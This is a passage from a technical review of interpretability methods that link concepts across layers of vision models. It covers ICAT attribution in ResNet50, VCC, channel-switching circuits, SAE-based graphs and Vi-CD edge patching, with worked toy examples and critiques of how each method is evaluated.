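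6. **Change one property at a time.** For a feature labelled "red breast", recolour the breast and leave its texture alone, then do the reverse. If only the colour matters, the label should be "red".

A feature that fails step 5 is better left with a number than with a name.

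## Linking concepts across layers and testing the links

Concept extraction and labelling treat each layer separately. They can show that an early layer of ResNet50 has a "red" concept and a later one has a "bird chest" concept, but not whether the network uses the first to compute the second. A concept graph adds these links. In Kim and colleagues' graph, each node is a concept, and each edge has an interlayer concept attribution (ICAT) score, which measures how much a source concept in layer $a$ contributes to a target concept in a later layer $b$.

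### Choosing the nodes

The ResNet50 dictionaries have up to 16,384 concepts per layer, so a graph of all of them would be unreadable. Kim and colleagues keep the few concepts that contribute most to the logit $y_c$ of the class they want to explain:

$$I_c(v_q) = \sum_i \mathrm{AT}(u_{iq},\, y_c)$$

Here $u_{iq}$ is the coefficient of concept $q$ at position $i$, and AT is any attribution method, applied to coefficients instead of pixels. For two similar classes, the published ResNet50 graph shows each class's top five concepts in every layer it covers, plus the top three that the classes share.

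The dictionary is the same for all images, but the coefficients come from one image, so the ranking can differ between images. Summing over positions can also hide a concept. If "wire mesh" contributes +1.2 at some positions and −1.1 at others, its total is only 0.1, so it will probably drop out of the graph even though it strongly affects the score at both sets of positions.

Choosing nodes this way limits what one can conclude from the edges. A strong edge between two important concepts is not evidence that the network's support for the class passes along that edge, because ICAT doesn't involve the class. For example, "red" and "bird chest" may both matter for "house finch" and have a strong edge between them, even if red influences the class mainly through other concepts in the later layer that the graph leaves out.

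### Building an edge step by step

1. **Isolate the sub-network.** Copy the part of the model between layers $a$ and $b$, here called $M_{ab}$. It takes the activations of layer $a$ and returns those of layer $b$, so no other layer can affect the score.
2. **Rebuild the source activations.** Replace the PFVs of layer $a$ with their concept approximation, $\hat{X}^a = U^a (V^a)^\top$. The coefficients in $U^a$ are now the inputs whose contributions one wants to know.
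3. **Run them forward.** This gives new activations for layer $b$, $\tilde{X}^b = M_{ab}(\hat{X}^a)$.
4. **Score the alignment with the target concept.** At each position $i$, take the cosine of the angle between the new PFV $\tilde{x}_i^b$ and the target concept vector $v_t^b$. Weight it by the target's coefficient $u_{it}^b$ at that position and add up the results:

$$S_{ab} = \sum_i u_{it}^b \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^b,\, v_t^b\big)$$

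5. **Attribute this score to the source coefficients.** Kim and colleagues settled on integrated gradients, with zero coefficients as the reference input.
6. **Sum over positions.** A source concept has one coefficient per position $p$, and its edge score is the total of their attributions:

$$\mathrm{ICAT}_{\mathrm{IG}}(v_q^a \to v_t^b) = \sum_p u_{pq}^a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_{ab}(\alpha \hat{X}^a,\, v_t^b)}{\partial u_{pq}^a}\, d\alpha$$

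In step 4, suppose the target concept has a coefficient of 2 at a position where the cosine is 0.6, and a coefficient of 0.5 at another where the cosine is 0.4. The score is 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4. Weighting by these coefficients makes the score depend mostly on positions where the target concept is strong. But at a position where Lasso gives the target a negative coefficient, a source concept raises the score by making the PFV less like the target.

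Two layers with 8,192 concepts each have 67 million possible edges, but each edge doesn't need its own pass. A single backward pass gives the derivative of one target concept's score with respect to every source coefficient. With five target concepts and 50 steps along the path, one pair of layers takes 250 passes through the sub-network.

### The earlier version used a projection

Kim and colleagues first scored such edges in 2024 with a method they called generalized integrated gradients. It follows the same path from zero to the rebuilt activations but measures how far each PFV extends in the target's direction:

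$$\mathrm{GIG}(v_q^a \to v_t^b) = \sum_p u_{pq}^a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \sum_i \langle \tilde{x}_i^b(\alpha),\, \bar{v}_t^b \rangle}{\partial u_{pq}^a}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{v}_t^b$ is the target concept vector scaled to length 1, and $\tilde{x}_i^b(\alpha)$ is the PFV produced when the source activations are scaled by $\alpha$. The 2024 method chose the nodes with the same formula, using the class as the target. The target vector had a 1 for that class and zeros elsewhere, and the attribution started from the class probability, not the logit.

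ICAT changed the edge score in two ways. First, it weights each position by the target's coefficients. Without this weighting, every position counts equally, and a large background can outweigh a small object. In a 14×14 layer, for example, 195 background positions with a projection of 0.05 each add up to 9.75, more than a single position on the beak with a projection of 5.

The other change is to use the cosine instead of the projection. A PFV of (3, 4) has a projection of 3 onto the direction (1, 0) and a cosine of 0.6 with it. If the PFV doubles to (6, 8), the projection doubles to 6 but the cosine stays at 0.6. Kim and colleagues prefer the cosine because differences in activation scale don't distort it. However, later layers respond to scale. A PFV of (0.03, 0) has a cosine of 1 with (1, 0) but would have very little effect on the next layer.

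### A toy edge

Suppose the source layer has two active concepts at a single position, "red" with a coefficient of 3 and "mesh" with a coefficient of 4. Red feeds the direction (1, 0) in the next layer and mesh feeds (0, 1), so the PFV there is (3, 4). The target concept is "red breast", with the vector (1, 0) and a weight of 1. The alignment is

$$S = \frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}} = .6$$

Removing mesh leaves a PFV of (3, 0) and raises the alignment to 1, while removing red leaves a PFV of (0, 4) and lowers the alignment to 0.

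To get the attributions by gradient times input, write $r$ for the red coefficient and $m$ for the mesh coefficient, so that $S = r/\sqrt{r^2+m^2}$. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial r} = \frac{m^2}{(r^2+m^2)^{3/2}} = \frac{16}{125}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial m} = \frac{-rm}{(r^2+m^2)^{3/2}} = -\frac{12}{125}$$

Multiplying by the coefficients gives 3 × .128 = +.384 for red and 4 × (−.096) = −.384 for mesh. The table compares these values with other ways of dividing the same PFV.

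| Quantity | Red | Mesh | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, gradient times input | .384 | −.384 | 0 |
| Fall in alignment when one removes the concept | .6 | −.4 | .2 |
| Projection onto the target | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sharing ratio, as in SRD | .36 | .64 | 1 |

Mesh supplies most of the PFV but adds nothing in the target's direction, so its sharing ratio is high and its projection score is zero. Its alignment score is negative because it turns the PFV away from the target. Mesh leaves the amount of "red breast" in the PFV at 3, so a negative ICAT score may only mean that something else is present at the same position, not that the source concept suppresses the target.

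### What scaling does to the attributions

The two alignment attributions sum to zero, and this isn't a coincidence of the chosen numbers. The short derivation below is not from Kim and colleagues.

Suppose the sub-network consists of convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and shortcuts, without any bias terms. Multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ then multiplies its output by $\alpha$. The cosine ignores the length of a vector, so the alignment score stays the same:

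$$S(\alpha U) = S(U) \quad \text{for all } \alpha > 0$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\sum_{p,q} u_{pq} \frac{\partial S}{\partial u_{pq}}(U) = 0$$

The left side is the sum of all the attributions by gradient times input, so every positive attribution has a negative counterpart somewhere. Differentiating the same equation with respect to a single coefficient gives

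$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial u_{pq}}(\alpha U) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial u_{pq}}(U)$$

At every point on the path from zero, the gradient is therefore the final gradient times a positive factor that is the same for all coefficients. Integrated gradients adds up these gradients and multiplies by the coefficients. This gives gradient times input, multiplied by one common number, so the two methods rank the concepts identically.

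That common number has no finite limit, because the integral of $1/\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is infinite. In practice one sums a finite number of equally spaced steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 network calls for integrated gradients. If the last step is at $\alpha = 1$, the number is about 3.6 for 20 steps and 6.3 for 300. Their proof of completeness doesn't apply here, because it requires a continuous function, and the cosine is undefined at zero and jumps there.

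*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* proves a related result for networks without biases. If scaling the input by $\alpha$ scales the output by $\alpha^k$, with $k$ at least 1, integrated gradients equals gradient times input, divided by $k$. The 2024 projection score has $k = 1$ in a sub-network without biases, so its attributions are finite and add up to the projection. The theorem doesn't cover the cosine, which has $k = 0$.

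If red is the only active concept in the toy example, the PFV is (3, 0) and the alignment is 1 however large red's coefficient is. The derivative is therefore zero, so red gets no credit even though it alone produces the target. The projection would give it a score of 3.

ResNet50 avoids these extremes because the shifts in its batch normalisation act as biases. These shifts don't shrink with the source activations, so at small values of $\alpha$ they dominate the output and can change which ReLUs are active. When all coefficients are zero, the shifts still produce a PFV, which normally has a defined alignment $S(0)$. The attributions then sum to $S(U) - S(0)$.

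If a bias in the toy example adds (0, 1) and the mesh coefficient is reduced to 3, the PFV is still (3, 4), but gradient times input now gives red +.384 and mesh −.288. Integrated gradients gives them about +1.02 and −.42. These sum to .6, the full alignment, because with the coefficients at zero the PFV is (0, 1), whose alignment with the target is zero. If the biases alone pointed partly towards the target, the concepts' values would sum to less than the full alignment. The size of an edge therefore depends partly on the biases, which don't depend on the photograph.

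### Inserting and deleting concepts

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) adapts the insertion and deletion tests used for pixels to concepts, calling them C-Insertion and C-Deletion. C-Deletion starts with the rebuilt activations of one layer, sets the coefficient of the most important concept to zero, runs the rest of the network, records the class score and continues down the ranking. C-Insertion starts with all the coefficients at zero and restores them.

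For the layer just before the logits, one can prove which concept rankings are best. The logit is a linear function of that layer's activations, so each concept adds a fixed amount equal to its coefficient times the effect of one unit of the concept. If three concepts add 4, 2 and −1 and there is no bias, the full logit is 5. Inserting the concepts from the largest to the smallest contribution gives logits of 4, 6 and 5, and deleting them in the same order gives 1, −1 and 0. No other order gives a higher logit at any insertion step or a lower one at any deletion step, because no other set of the same size has a larger sum.

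Fel and colleagues prove in this way that gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion, which removes one concept at a time, all rank concepts in the best possible order. Their formula for integrated gradients contains a stray factor of ½, which violates completeness but doesn't change the ranking. The plain gradient has no such guarantee because it doesn't account for how much of a concept is present.

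Kim and colleagues cited Fel and colleagues' results in 2024 as their reason for building on integrated gradients. But integrated gradients is one of four methods that tie under the theorem, which covers only the last linear step. All the edges between hidden layers of ResNet50 pass through ReLUs, where the contributions of concepts no longer simply add up. Fel and colleagues also tested earlier blocks of ResNet50, averaging over ten ImageNet classes, and found that importance scores were generally less faithful there than near the end. Choosing a method for edges therefore requires testing between layers.

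### The test between layers

The interlayer version replaces the class score with the response of a target concept. It ranks the source concepts by edge score, deletes or inserts them one at a time, runs the sub-network $M_{ab}$ and measures how well layer $b$ matches the target. If the ranking is right, deletion should quickly weaken the match and insertion should quickly restore it.

Both papers by Kim and colleagues use the position with the best match instead of averaging over the layer. The 2024 paper gives the example of a dog's nose, which may occupy less than a tenth of the image. Removing the nose's source concepts would affect only one or two PFVs, so an average would barely change. But the best position can change during the test. If deletion lowers the match on the nose from .8 to .2 but another position has a match of .5, the recorded value falls only to .5.

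In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested five transitions in ResNet50, between blocks 1.2, 2.3, 3.0, 3.2, 3.5 and 4.2. They used 20 random validation images and the five most important target concepts, and measured the match by projection. They compared deleting and inserting concepts in the order given by generalized integrated gradients with doing so in random order. With generalized integrated gradients, the deletion curves fell and the insertion curves rose much faster in every transition.

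Random order is a weak baseline, however. In block 3.2, a PFV contains only about 27 of the 8,192 concepts, so many random deletions don't affect the PFVs that matter for the target. Doing better than random order shows that the scores carry some information about the links, but not that integrated gradients is a good way to compute them.

The 2026 test is more informative. Kim and colleagues used 100 validation images and measured the match by cosine similarity. They compared integrated gradients with gradient times input, LRP, SHAP and DeepLIFT, which traces how activations differ from those on a reference input. Integrated gradients had the steepest curves in both deletion and insertion.

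Integrated gradients outperformed gradient times input, which also shows that the biases matter in practice. In a sub-network without biases, both methods would have ranked the concepts in the same order and produced the same curves. The result supports integrated gradients for ordinary ResNets but may not hold for a network trained without biases.

### Why insertion can overshoot

Kim and colleagues divide every value by the match with all concepts in place, so an insertion curve should end at 1. With integrated gradients, some curves rose above 1 before returning to it. The toy example shows how this can happen, since its alignment is .6 with both concepts present but 1 with red alone. Inserting red first therefore raises the curve to 1/.6 ≈ 1.67, and adding mesh brings it back to 1.

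According to the 2026 paper, the overshoot implies that adding only the positively attributed concepts can activate the target more strongly than adding all of them. This doesn't follow when the measure is a cosine. In the toy example, the amount of "red breast" is 3 with or without mesh, and only the other content of the PFV changes.

The 2024 curves also exceeded 1, even though they used the projection, which mesh doesn't affect. Source concepts that really oppose the target could explain this. For example, if one source concept contributes (4, 0) and another contributes (−1, 0), the total projection is 3, and the positive contribution alone gives 4/3 ≈ 1.33. Plotting both measures for the same image would help distinguish suppression of the target from dilution by other content.

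### How far the test supports the edges

The attribution and the test measure almost the same thing, since ICAT divides up a weighted sum of cosines and the test tracks the largest cosine. The other methods presumably attributed the same score, so this overlap alone doesn't favour integrated gradients. But integrated gradients also shares the test's reference input, because it follows the activations from zero to their full size, while gradient times input uses only the gradient at full size. Part of integrated gradients' advantage may come from this resemblance to the test, as with RISE in the pixel tests.

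A steep curve therefore supports the claim that the top-ranked source concepts control the alignment with the target. It can't show that alignment is the right measure of how much of the target concept the network has computed, because the test uses no other measure.

Another weakness is that ICAT runs the sub-network on rebuilt activations, which omit whatever the concepts don't explain. In block 3.2, that is almost half of a PFV's squared length. The edges therefore explain how the network responds to the approximation. The test can't reveal the loss because its baseline is the match that the approximation produces, not the match in the original network.

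Setting coefficients to zero can also create activations that never occur naturally. Fel and colleagues measured how far rebuilt activations lie from real ones, and k-means had the best or joint best score on all three networks they tested. Their version of k-means replaced each activation with a single centroid, which is bound to lie close to real data. Kim and colleagues add up several centroids with Lasso and then delete some of them, so the result doesn't carry over to their method. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that removing features is less of a concern in linear models, where it causes no strange interactions. This applies to the step before the logits, which is linear, but not to the layers between two ResNet50 blocks.

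Even a good result might reveal little about what the network has learned. Integrated gradients estimates which inputs influence a function's output, and it can do this for a network with random weights too. If the curves were just as steep for a random network, the test would validate the attribution arithmetic but not show whether the graph reveals anything about classification.

Kim and colleagues also tested the links between layers on only one architecture, ResNet50. They show a graph for ViT-g/14, a very large vision transformer, but no similar test. Success on ResNet50 may not transfer, because layer normalisation largely removes a token's scale. When integrated gradients shrinks all the source tokens by the same factor, the output of the next attention step hardly changes until the tokens are almost zero, while the content on the shortcut shrinks steadily. The attributions that pass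 through this attention step therefore sum to nearly zero, as they do with gradient times input, and the ranking may depend too much on the shortcut.

Links between concepts can be tested in transformers. In the thesis *Discovering sparse concept graphs for mechanistic interpretability in vision transformers*, Giordano (2025) built a concept graph from SAE features in a ViT and checked its links by deleting and inserting concepts. Giordano reports that the links were consistent with the model's behaviour.

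In 2024, Kim and colleagues described their graph as a causal explanation. The 2026 paper disclaims formal causal identification, including for the graph, and leaves stronger interventions to future work. This caution is justified because deleting source concepts, though an intervention, acts on an approximation of the activations inside a copied part of the network.

### Controls that would strengthen the evidence

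The most useful addition would be a test of specificity. It would delete the concepts that rank highest for "bird chest", then measure alignment with both "bird chest" and other target concepts at the same position. If alignment with "bird chest" falls sharply while alignment with "round head" hardly changes, the edges describe a link specific to "bird chest". If alignment with every target falls equally, the deleted concepts may simply be the largest parts of the activation, so removing them lowers alignment with any target.

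ICAT's ranking should also clearly beat two stronger baselines than random order. The first ranks source concepts by the size of their coefficients, which requires no attribution. The second ranks them by the cosine between their vectors and the target vector, and is suited to blocks within the same ResNet stage, such as 3.0 and 3.2. Shortcuts carry activations between these blocks in the same channels, so a concept can persist without the network computing anything new from it. The cosine ranking would measure how much of an edge comes from such copying.

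The test should measure at least one outcome that the attribution didn't use. Two are easy to add: the projection onto the target, and the coefficient that Lasso assigns to the target when it decomposes the new PFV. One can also feed the changed layer into the rest of the network and record the class logit. To test whether red matters for "house finch" because of its link to "bird chest", one can delete red in the source layer but restore the bird-chest coefficient to its original value in the later layer. If the logit recovers, much of red's influence passes through "bird chest".

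Two changes would make the intervention more realistic. The first is to add the residual back to the source activations before every run, so that the test starts from the network's real state. One could also treat the residual as an extra node to see how much of the target depends on it. The second is to replace a deleted coefficient not only with zero but also with its average over many images, or with its value from another image as in activation patching. An edge that matters only when the replacement is zero is probably an artefact.

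The links should also be tested with new images and a second concept dictionary. In 2024, Kim and colleagues extracted their concepts from the ImageNet validation set and drew the test images from the same set. New images would show whether the links hold beyond the sample that defined the concepts, and a second dictionary would show whether they depend on one particular extraction. Running the whole procedure on a network with random weights would give a baseline that a trained network has to exceed.

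One can also test edges by using them to change the model's behaviour. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) find sparse sets of edges in vision transformers and use them to steer the models. In their opening example, steering changes a description of a boy with a baseball bat into one of a boy with a "weapon bat". The equivalent for a concept graph would be to predict from its edges how weakening the link from red to bird chest will change the "house finch" score, and then to weaken that link in the original network.

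## Other ways to build a graph or circuit

ICAT is one of several ways to link the parts of an image classifier. The alternatives use different nodes or score their edges differently, and some describe a whole class instead of a single image.

### Early circuits and concept relevance propagation

Olah and colleagues introduced the idea of a circuit in *Zoom In* (2020). A circuit is a subgraph of a network, made up of some of its units and the connections between them. Researchers traced the first ones by hand in InceptionV1, a convolutional network. They found, for example, that colour-contrast detectors feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), Kwon, Lee and Choi point out that analysing weights and activations by hand doesn't scale to large models.

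Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, automates part of this work. Its nodes are channels, and it explains one image at a time. Ordinary LRP passes the relevance of a class score down through all channels, whereas CRP keeps only the relevance that passes through chosen channels. Suppose the logit for "house finch" is 10 and a "bird chest" channel receives a relevance of 4 from it. CRP sets the relevance of the other channels in that layer to zero and passes only the 4 further down. If a "red" channel in the preceding layer receives 1.5 of that 4, the edge from red to bird chest has a strength of 1.5.

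Unlike an ICAT score, this score measures how much of the evidence for the class passes along the edge. But it depends on the choice of LRP rule, and a single channel often responds to several unrelated things. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* also raises the problem with channels in its criticism of methods of this kind, and adds that they explain single images rather than classes.

### One graph for a whole class

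The VCC method builds one graph per class from 50 images:

1. Start at the deepest chosen layer and divide each image into regions by clustering that layer's PFVs. Then divide each region further by clustering the PFVs of the next lower layer, and continue down to the lowest chosen layer.
2. Cut out each region, set everything around it to zero, run it through the network and average the resulting PFVs over all positions.
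3. In each layer, sort these averages into 25 clusters with k-means and drop the clusters that contain too few images. The remaining centroids are the nodes.
4. Score the edges with interlayer testing with concept activation vectors (ITCAV).

ITCAV first trains a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's regions from random images, using the activations of the earlier layer $j$. The vector $V_j$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary points towards the concept. For each region $x$ of the later concept, with activations $z = f_j(x)$ in layer $j$, the method then checks whether a small step along $V_j$ would bring the activations of the later layer $l$ closer to the later centroid $q_l$:

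$$S(x) = -\nabla_z \big\| f_l(z) - q_l \big\| \cdot V_j$$

The edge weight is the share of regions with a positive $S(x)$. The paper describes the score this way but omits the minus sign from its formula, which would make a step towards the later concept count as negative.

Because the weight counts only signs, it doesn't measure the strength of a link. An earlier concept that moves every region slightly closer gets a weight of 1, while one that moves half of them much closer and the rest slightly away gets 0.5. A weight of 0.5 is also expected if there is no link, so the method repeats the calculation with 20 sets of random images and keeps only edges that differ significantly from 0.5. An edge with a weight of 0.2 can pass this test, but its earlier concept usually moves the activations away from the later one. The average weights for ResNet50's four stages are .414, .554, .476 and .917.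 The averages for the first and third stages are below 0.5, so some of the edges there must be too, and these don't indicate weak support.

The paper tests each part of the method separately. The average region in ResNet50 grows from 4.2% of the image in the first stage to 47.9% in the last, in line with the receptive field, whereas ACE's regions stay at about 2%. This is weak evidence because every region is part of a region from the layer above, so the regions have to shrink towards the lower layers. To test the nodes, the paper subtracts a concept vector from the activations, which reduces accuracy faster than subtracting a random direction.

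The paper tests the edges by averaging the weights along all paths from a concept to the class and comparing the result with the class logits of the concept's regions. It reports a positive correlation but no coefficient. The logits are summed, not averaged, so a concept can score high just by having many regions. Forty regions with a logit of 5 each sum to 200, compared with 80 for ten regions with a logit of 8 each. Averaging along a path also hides breaks in it, since weights of 1 and 0 give the same result as two weights of 0.5.

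A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and a graph of all layers takes about 36 hours.

### Switching off single channels

Granular Concept Circuits (Kwon et al., ICCV 2025) uses interventions instead of gradients. The nodes are channels in a convolutional network, or single entries inside the MLP in a transformer. The method picks the channels whose activation on a query image ranks in the top 1% across the dataset. Each of these channels becomes the root of its own circuit, which the method extends one layer at a time. One photograph of a scoreboard yielded 17 circuits.

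To find the edges from source channel $s$, the method sets it to zero and measures the fall in every channel $t$ of the next layer. It ignores increases and scales the falls so that they sum to 1:

$$S_{\mathrm{NS}}(s \to t) = \frac{\max(0,\; a_t - a_t^{\,s=0})}{\sum_{t'} \max(0,\; a_{t'} - a_{t'}^{\,s=0})}$$

If switching off "red" lowers one channel by 6 and another by 3 but raises a third by 2, their scores are ⅔, ⅓ and 0. The method keeps only edges with unusually high scores, so it leaves out every edge through which one channel suppresses another.

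A second score removes edges between channels that seem unrelated. It compares the images $T_s$ that activate the source most strongly with the corresponding images $T_t$ for the target:

$$S_{\mathrm{SF}}(s \to t) = \frac{|T_s \cap T_t|}{|T_s|}$$

The edge stays in the circuit only if this overlap is at least the average for the target layer. The filter makes circuits easier to read but can remove the edges where the network combines several properties into a new one. For example, the strongest images for "red" may show fire engines and tomatoes, while those for "bird chest" show birds. The overlap could be close to zero even if switching off "red" halves the activation of "bird chest". A later channel that only copies "red" would pass the filter easily.

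Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits with 100 ImageNet images. They switched off all the channels in the circuits and compared the average logit with the averages from two controls, in which they switched off the same number of channels.

| Network | Nothing switched off | Channels in the circuits off | Channels outside the circuits off | Random channels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
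| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

The circuits clearly contain important channels, especially in the ResNets. But the method starts from channels that are unusually active for the image, and switching off a similar number of highly active channels, chosen without tracing edges, might lower the logit just as much. The table is therefore better evidence for the choice of nodes than for the edges.

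Kwon and colleagues tested the edges only in the last block of ResNet50. Deleting them in order of $S_{\mathrm{NS}}$ lowered performance, and inserting them raised it. Performance changed slightly faster with a 2024 method by Rajaram and colleagues, which multiplies activations by gradients and builds a single circuit from a few example images. The interventions therefore had no clear advantage in ranking the edges. However, Kwon and colleagues' circuits produced a larger total drop in performance, which they attribute to describing several concepts separately.

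In a study with 33 participants, the circuits scored 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for covering its different concepts. Of the participants, 70% found that the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than VCC did. These ratings measure how plausible the circuits seem to people, not how faithfully they describe the model's computation.

### SAE features as nodes

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025) builds a graph from the SAE features that its human raters had judged for interpretability. Every attention step and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, which holds the running content of the tokens. After each layer, the method rewrites this stream as SAE features plus an error term. The error term gets its own node, so the graph shows when a later feature depends on something the SAE features missed.

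The edges use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an intervention from gradients. For an earlier feature with activation $u$ and a later one with activation $d$, the score is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the class logit minus the mean logit of all classes, and $u'$ is the median of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose a "red" feature has an activation of 3 and a median of 1. If each unit of red raises "bird chest" by 0.5 and each unit of bird chest raises $m$ by 0.8, the edge scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8. Like CRP's score, this includes the effect on the class. It is exact only if the network responds linearly between the median and the actual activation.

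The method first picks the most important features in the last layer. It then works backward to the first layer, picking the features in each layer with the strongest edges to those already chosen. The study treats each feature's average activation over all tokens as one node, which reduces computation to a few seconds per image. As a result, the graph doesn't show where in the image a feature was active or which token passed content to which.

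The study tested three properties on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness is the share of $m$ that remains when only the circuit's features keep their activations and the rest take their median values, measured relative to an empty circuit. Necessity is the share that disappears when the circuit's features take their median values instead. Causality is the average relative drop in the circuit's later features after removing its features from an earlier layer. The table gives the results for an ordinary ViT as percentages averaged over circuits of different sizes.

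| Circuit | Faithfulness | Necessity | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 78.1 | 35.6 |
| Features ranked by total effect | 64.9 | 94.2 | 46.9 |
| Features ranked by edges to chosen features | 74.2 | 93.4 | 48.6 |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 99.6 | 54.5 |
| Single neurons, with both improvements | 61.4 | 94.2 | not tested |

The gradient correction rescales or blocks some backward paths because raw gradients in ViTs are noisy. It raised faithfulness by about 20 points, twice as much as the better choice of features did. With both improvements, faithfulness was 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP.

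Even random features score 78.1% on necessity, so a high necessity score is weak evidence that a circuit is good. Causality is the most relevant measure for a concept graph because it is the only one that tests links between features. The chosen circuits have a much smaller advantage over random ones on causality (54.5% against 35.6%) than on sufficiency, so the evidence for the links is weaker than the evidence that the chosen features suffice for the class score. The study caps each score at 100%, so readers can't tell from the table whether a circuit produces a higher class score than the full model.

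The graph covers attention and MLPs only through their gradients. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, make the MLPs explicit with transcoders. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output through a few active features. Each feature therefore stands for part of a computation. Yang and colleagues hold the attention weights and other non-linear steps at their values for one input, which makes the model linear around that input. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

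$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of $t$'s value before its activation function. These contributions add up to that value, but the graph can't explain why a token attended to one patch and not another, because the attention weights are fixed.

Yang and colleagues applied this to the language part of Gemma-3-4B, a model that gives text answers to questions about images. Human experts drew the final circuits. The method leaves out the image encoder, the part most like an image classifier. Transcoders would show what each of ViT-Base's 12 MLPs adds, but only if they reproduced those MLPs accurately.

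### Patching the edges between attention heads

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. Unlike attribution patching, it runs the changed network, so it needs no linear approximation. Vi-CD, a method by Żukowska and colleagues, uses activation patching to find one circuit per class in ViTs.

The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the logits. Each head or MLP adds its output to the residual stream, which all later nodes read. An edge is the part of a later node's input that comes from one earlier node. Vi-CD treats the heads of a layer as separate senders but gives them a single shared input, so an edge into one head reaches every head in that layer. By my count of the connections Żukowska and colleagues list, ViT-Base, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 2,041 possible edges, compared with 11,611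 if every head had its own input.

 To remove the finch from the network's input, Vi-CD uses images from a dataset called ForAug, which cuts the object out of a photograph and fills the gap with plausible background. The search then works as follows:

1. Take 128 images of the class that the model classifies correctly, along with their inpainted versions.
2. Run the inpainted images and store what every node adds to the residual stream.
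3. Start with all edges in the circuit. Take one edge and replace its content with the stored content from the inpainted image.
4. If the target logit hardly changes, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
5. Repeat this for the remaining edges, then measure how often the finished circuit still classifies the original images correctly.

If $r_u(x)$ is what node $u$ adds for the original image and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is what it adds for the inpainted one, node $v$ receives

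$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \Big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \Big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for all others. As a simplified example with single numbers, let three heads send 5, 2 and 1 to an MLP for the original image, and 1, 2 and 0 for the inpainted one. The MLP normally receives 8. If only the first head's edge is in the circuit, it receives 5 + 2 + 0 = 7. Cutting the second head's edge changes nothing because the head sends 2 in both cases.

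The second head may still matter for the prediction. For example, it might respond to a bird feeder in the background. Because the feeder is in both images, Vi-CD removes the head's edge even if the network relies on that head to recognise a house finch. Żukowska and colleagues want this effect because they are looking for the pathways that process the object. Checking whether a classifier relies on the background would require different pairs, such as images of the same finch with and without the feeder.

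Inpainting avoids the blank areas that make many deletion tests hard to interpret. But the patched network still combines activations from two different images, and this mixture may never occur naturally.

### Faithfulness and circuit size

On a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD's circuits reached nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an edge's content by the gradient at the receiving node, and with EAP-IG, a version that uses integrated gradients. EAP did little better than removing edges at random. EAP-IG did better but needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD for comparable accuracy. Using 10 integration steps instead of 3 made little difference. On OpenCLIP, Vi-CD again needed far fewer edges than the other methods.

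This is good evidence that patching finds smaller circuits than these gradient methods. It doesn't rule out better gradient methods, because Żukowska and colleagues mention no gradient correction like the one that helped the residual replacement model so much. Vi-CD also chooses its edges with the same kind of patching that the test uses. The search uses the logit and the test uses accuracy, but the two measures are closely related.

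Żukowska and colleagues set the thresholds for removing an edge, which vary by class, so that the circuits keep more than 80% of the performance. Good accuracy is therefore partly built into the search, and the circuit's size is the more informative result. The paper is inconsistent about the number of classes tested. The main text refers to every ImageNet class, one appendix refers to ten, and a table lists thresholds for twenty.

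The accuracy test uses only images of the target class, so a circuit that predicted "house finch" for every bird would pass. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes and testing whether the merged circuit can distinguish those classes, with random edges as a control. A direct test would run the house finch circuit on images of juncos and count how often it still predicted "house finch".

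High accuracy also shows only that the circuit is sufficient. Suppose one attention head recognises the finch by its head and another by its wing, and either is enough for the correct prediction. Removing the first attention head's edge hardly changes the logit, so Vi-CD discards it. Removing the second's edge would then destroy the prediction, so Vi-CD keeps it. If Vi-CD had tested the edges in the opposite order, it would have kept the first instead. Both circuits are faithful by the paper's definition, but each omits one of the two sources of evidence.

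Steering provides a more independent test, because it changes the full model instead of restricting it to the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues weakened the weapon-related directions along the edges of three weapon circuits in OpenCLIP, using a retrieval task in which captions contain misleading references to weapons. The table shows how often the model retrieved a manipulated caption, with random sets of the same number of edges as a control. Without steering, the rate was 11.68%.

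| Circuit | Steering along the circuit | Steering along random edges |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | 5.15% | 9.09% |
| Revolver | 5.69% | 9.23% |
| Rifle | 4.86% | 8.79% |

The circuits clearly work better than random edges, but random edges alone produce around 40% of the improvement, so the circuits can't be credited with all of it.

### Whether repeated runs find the same circuit

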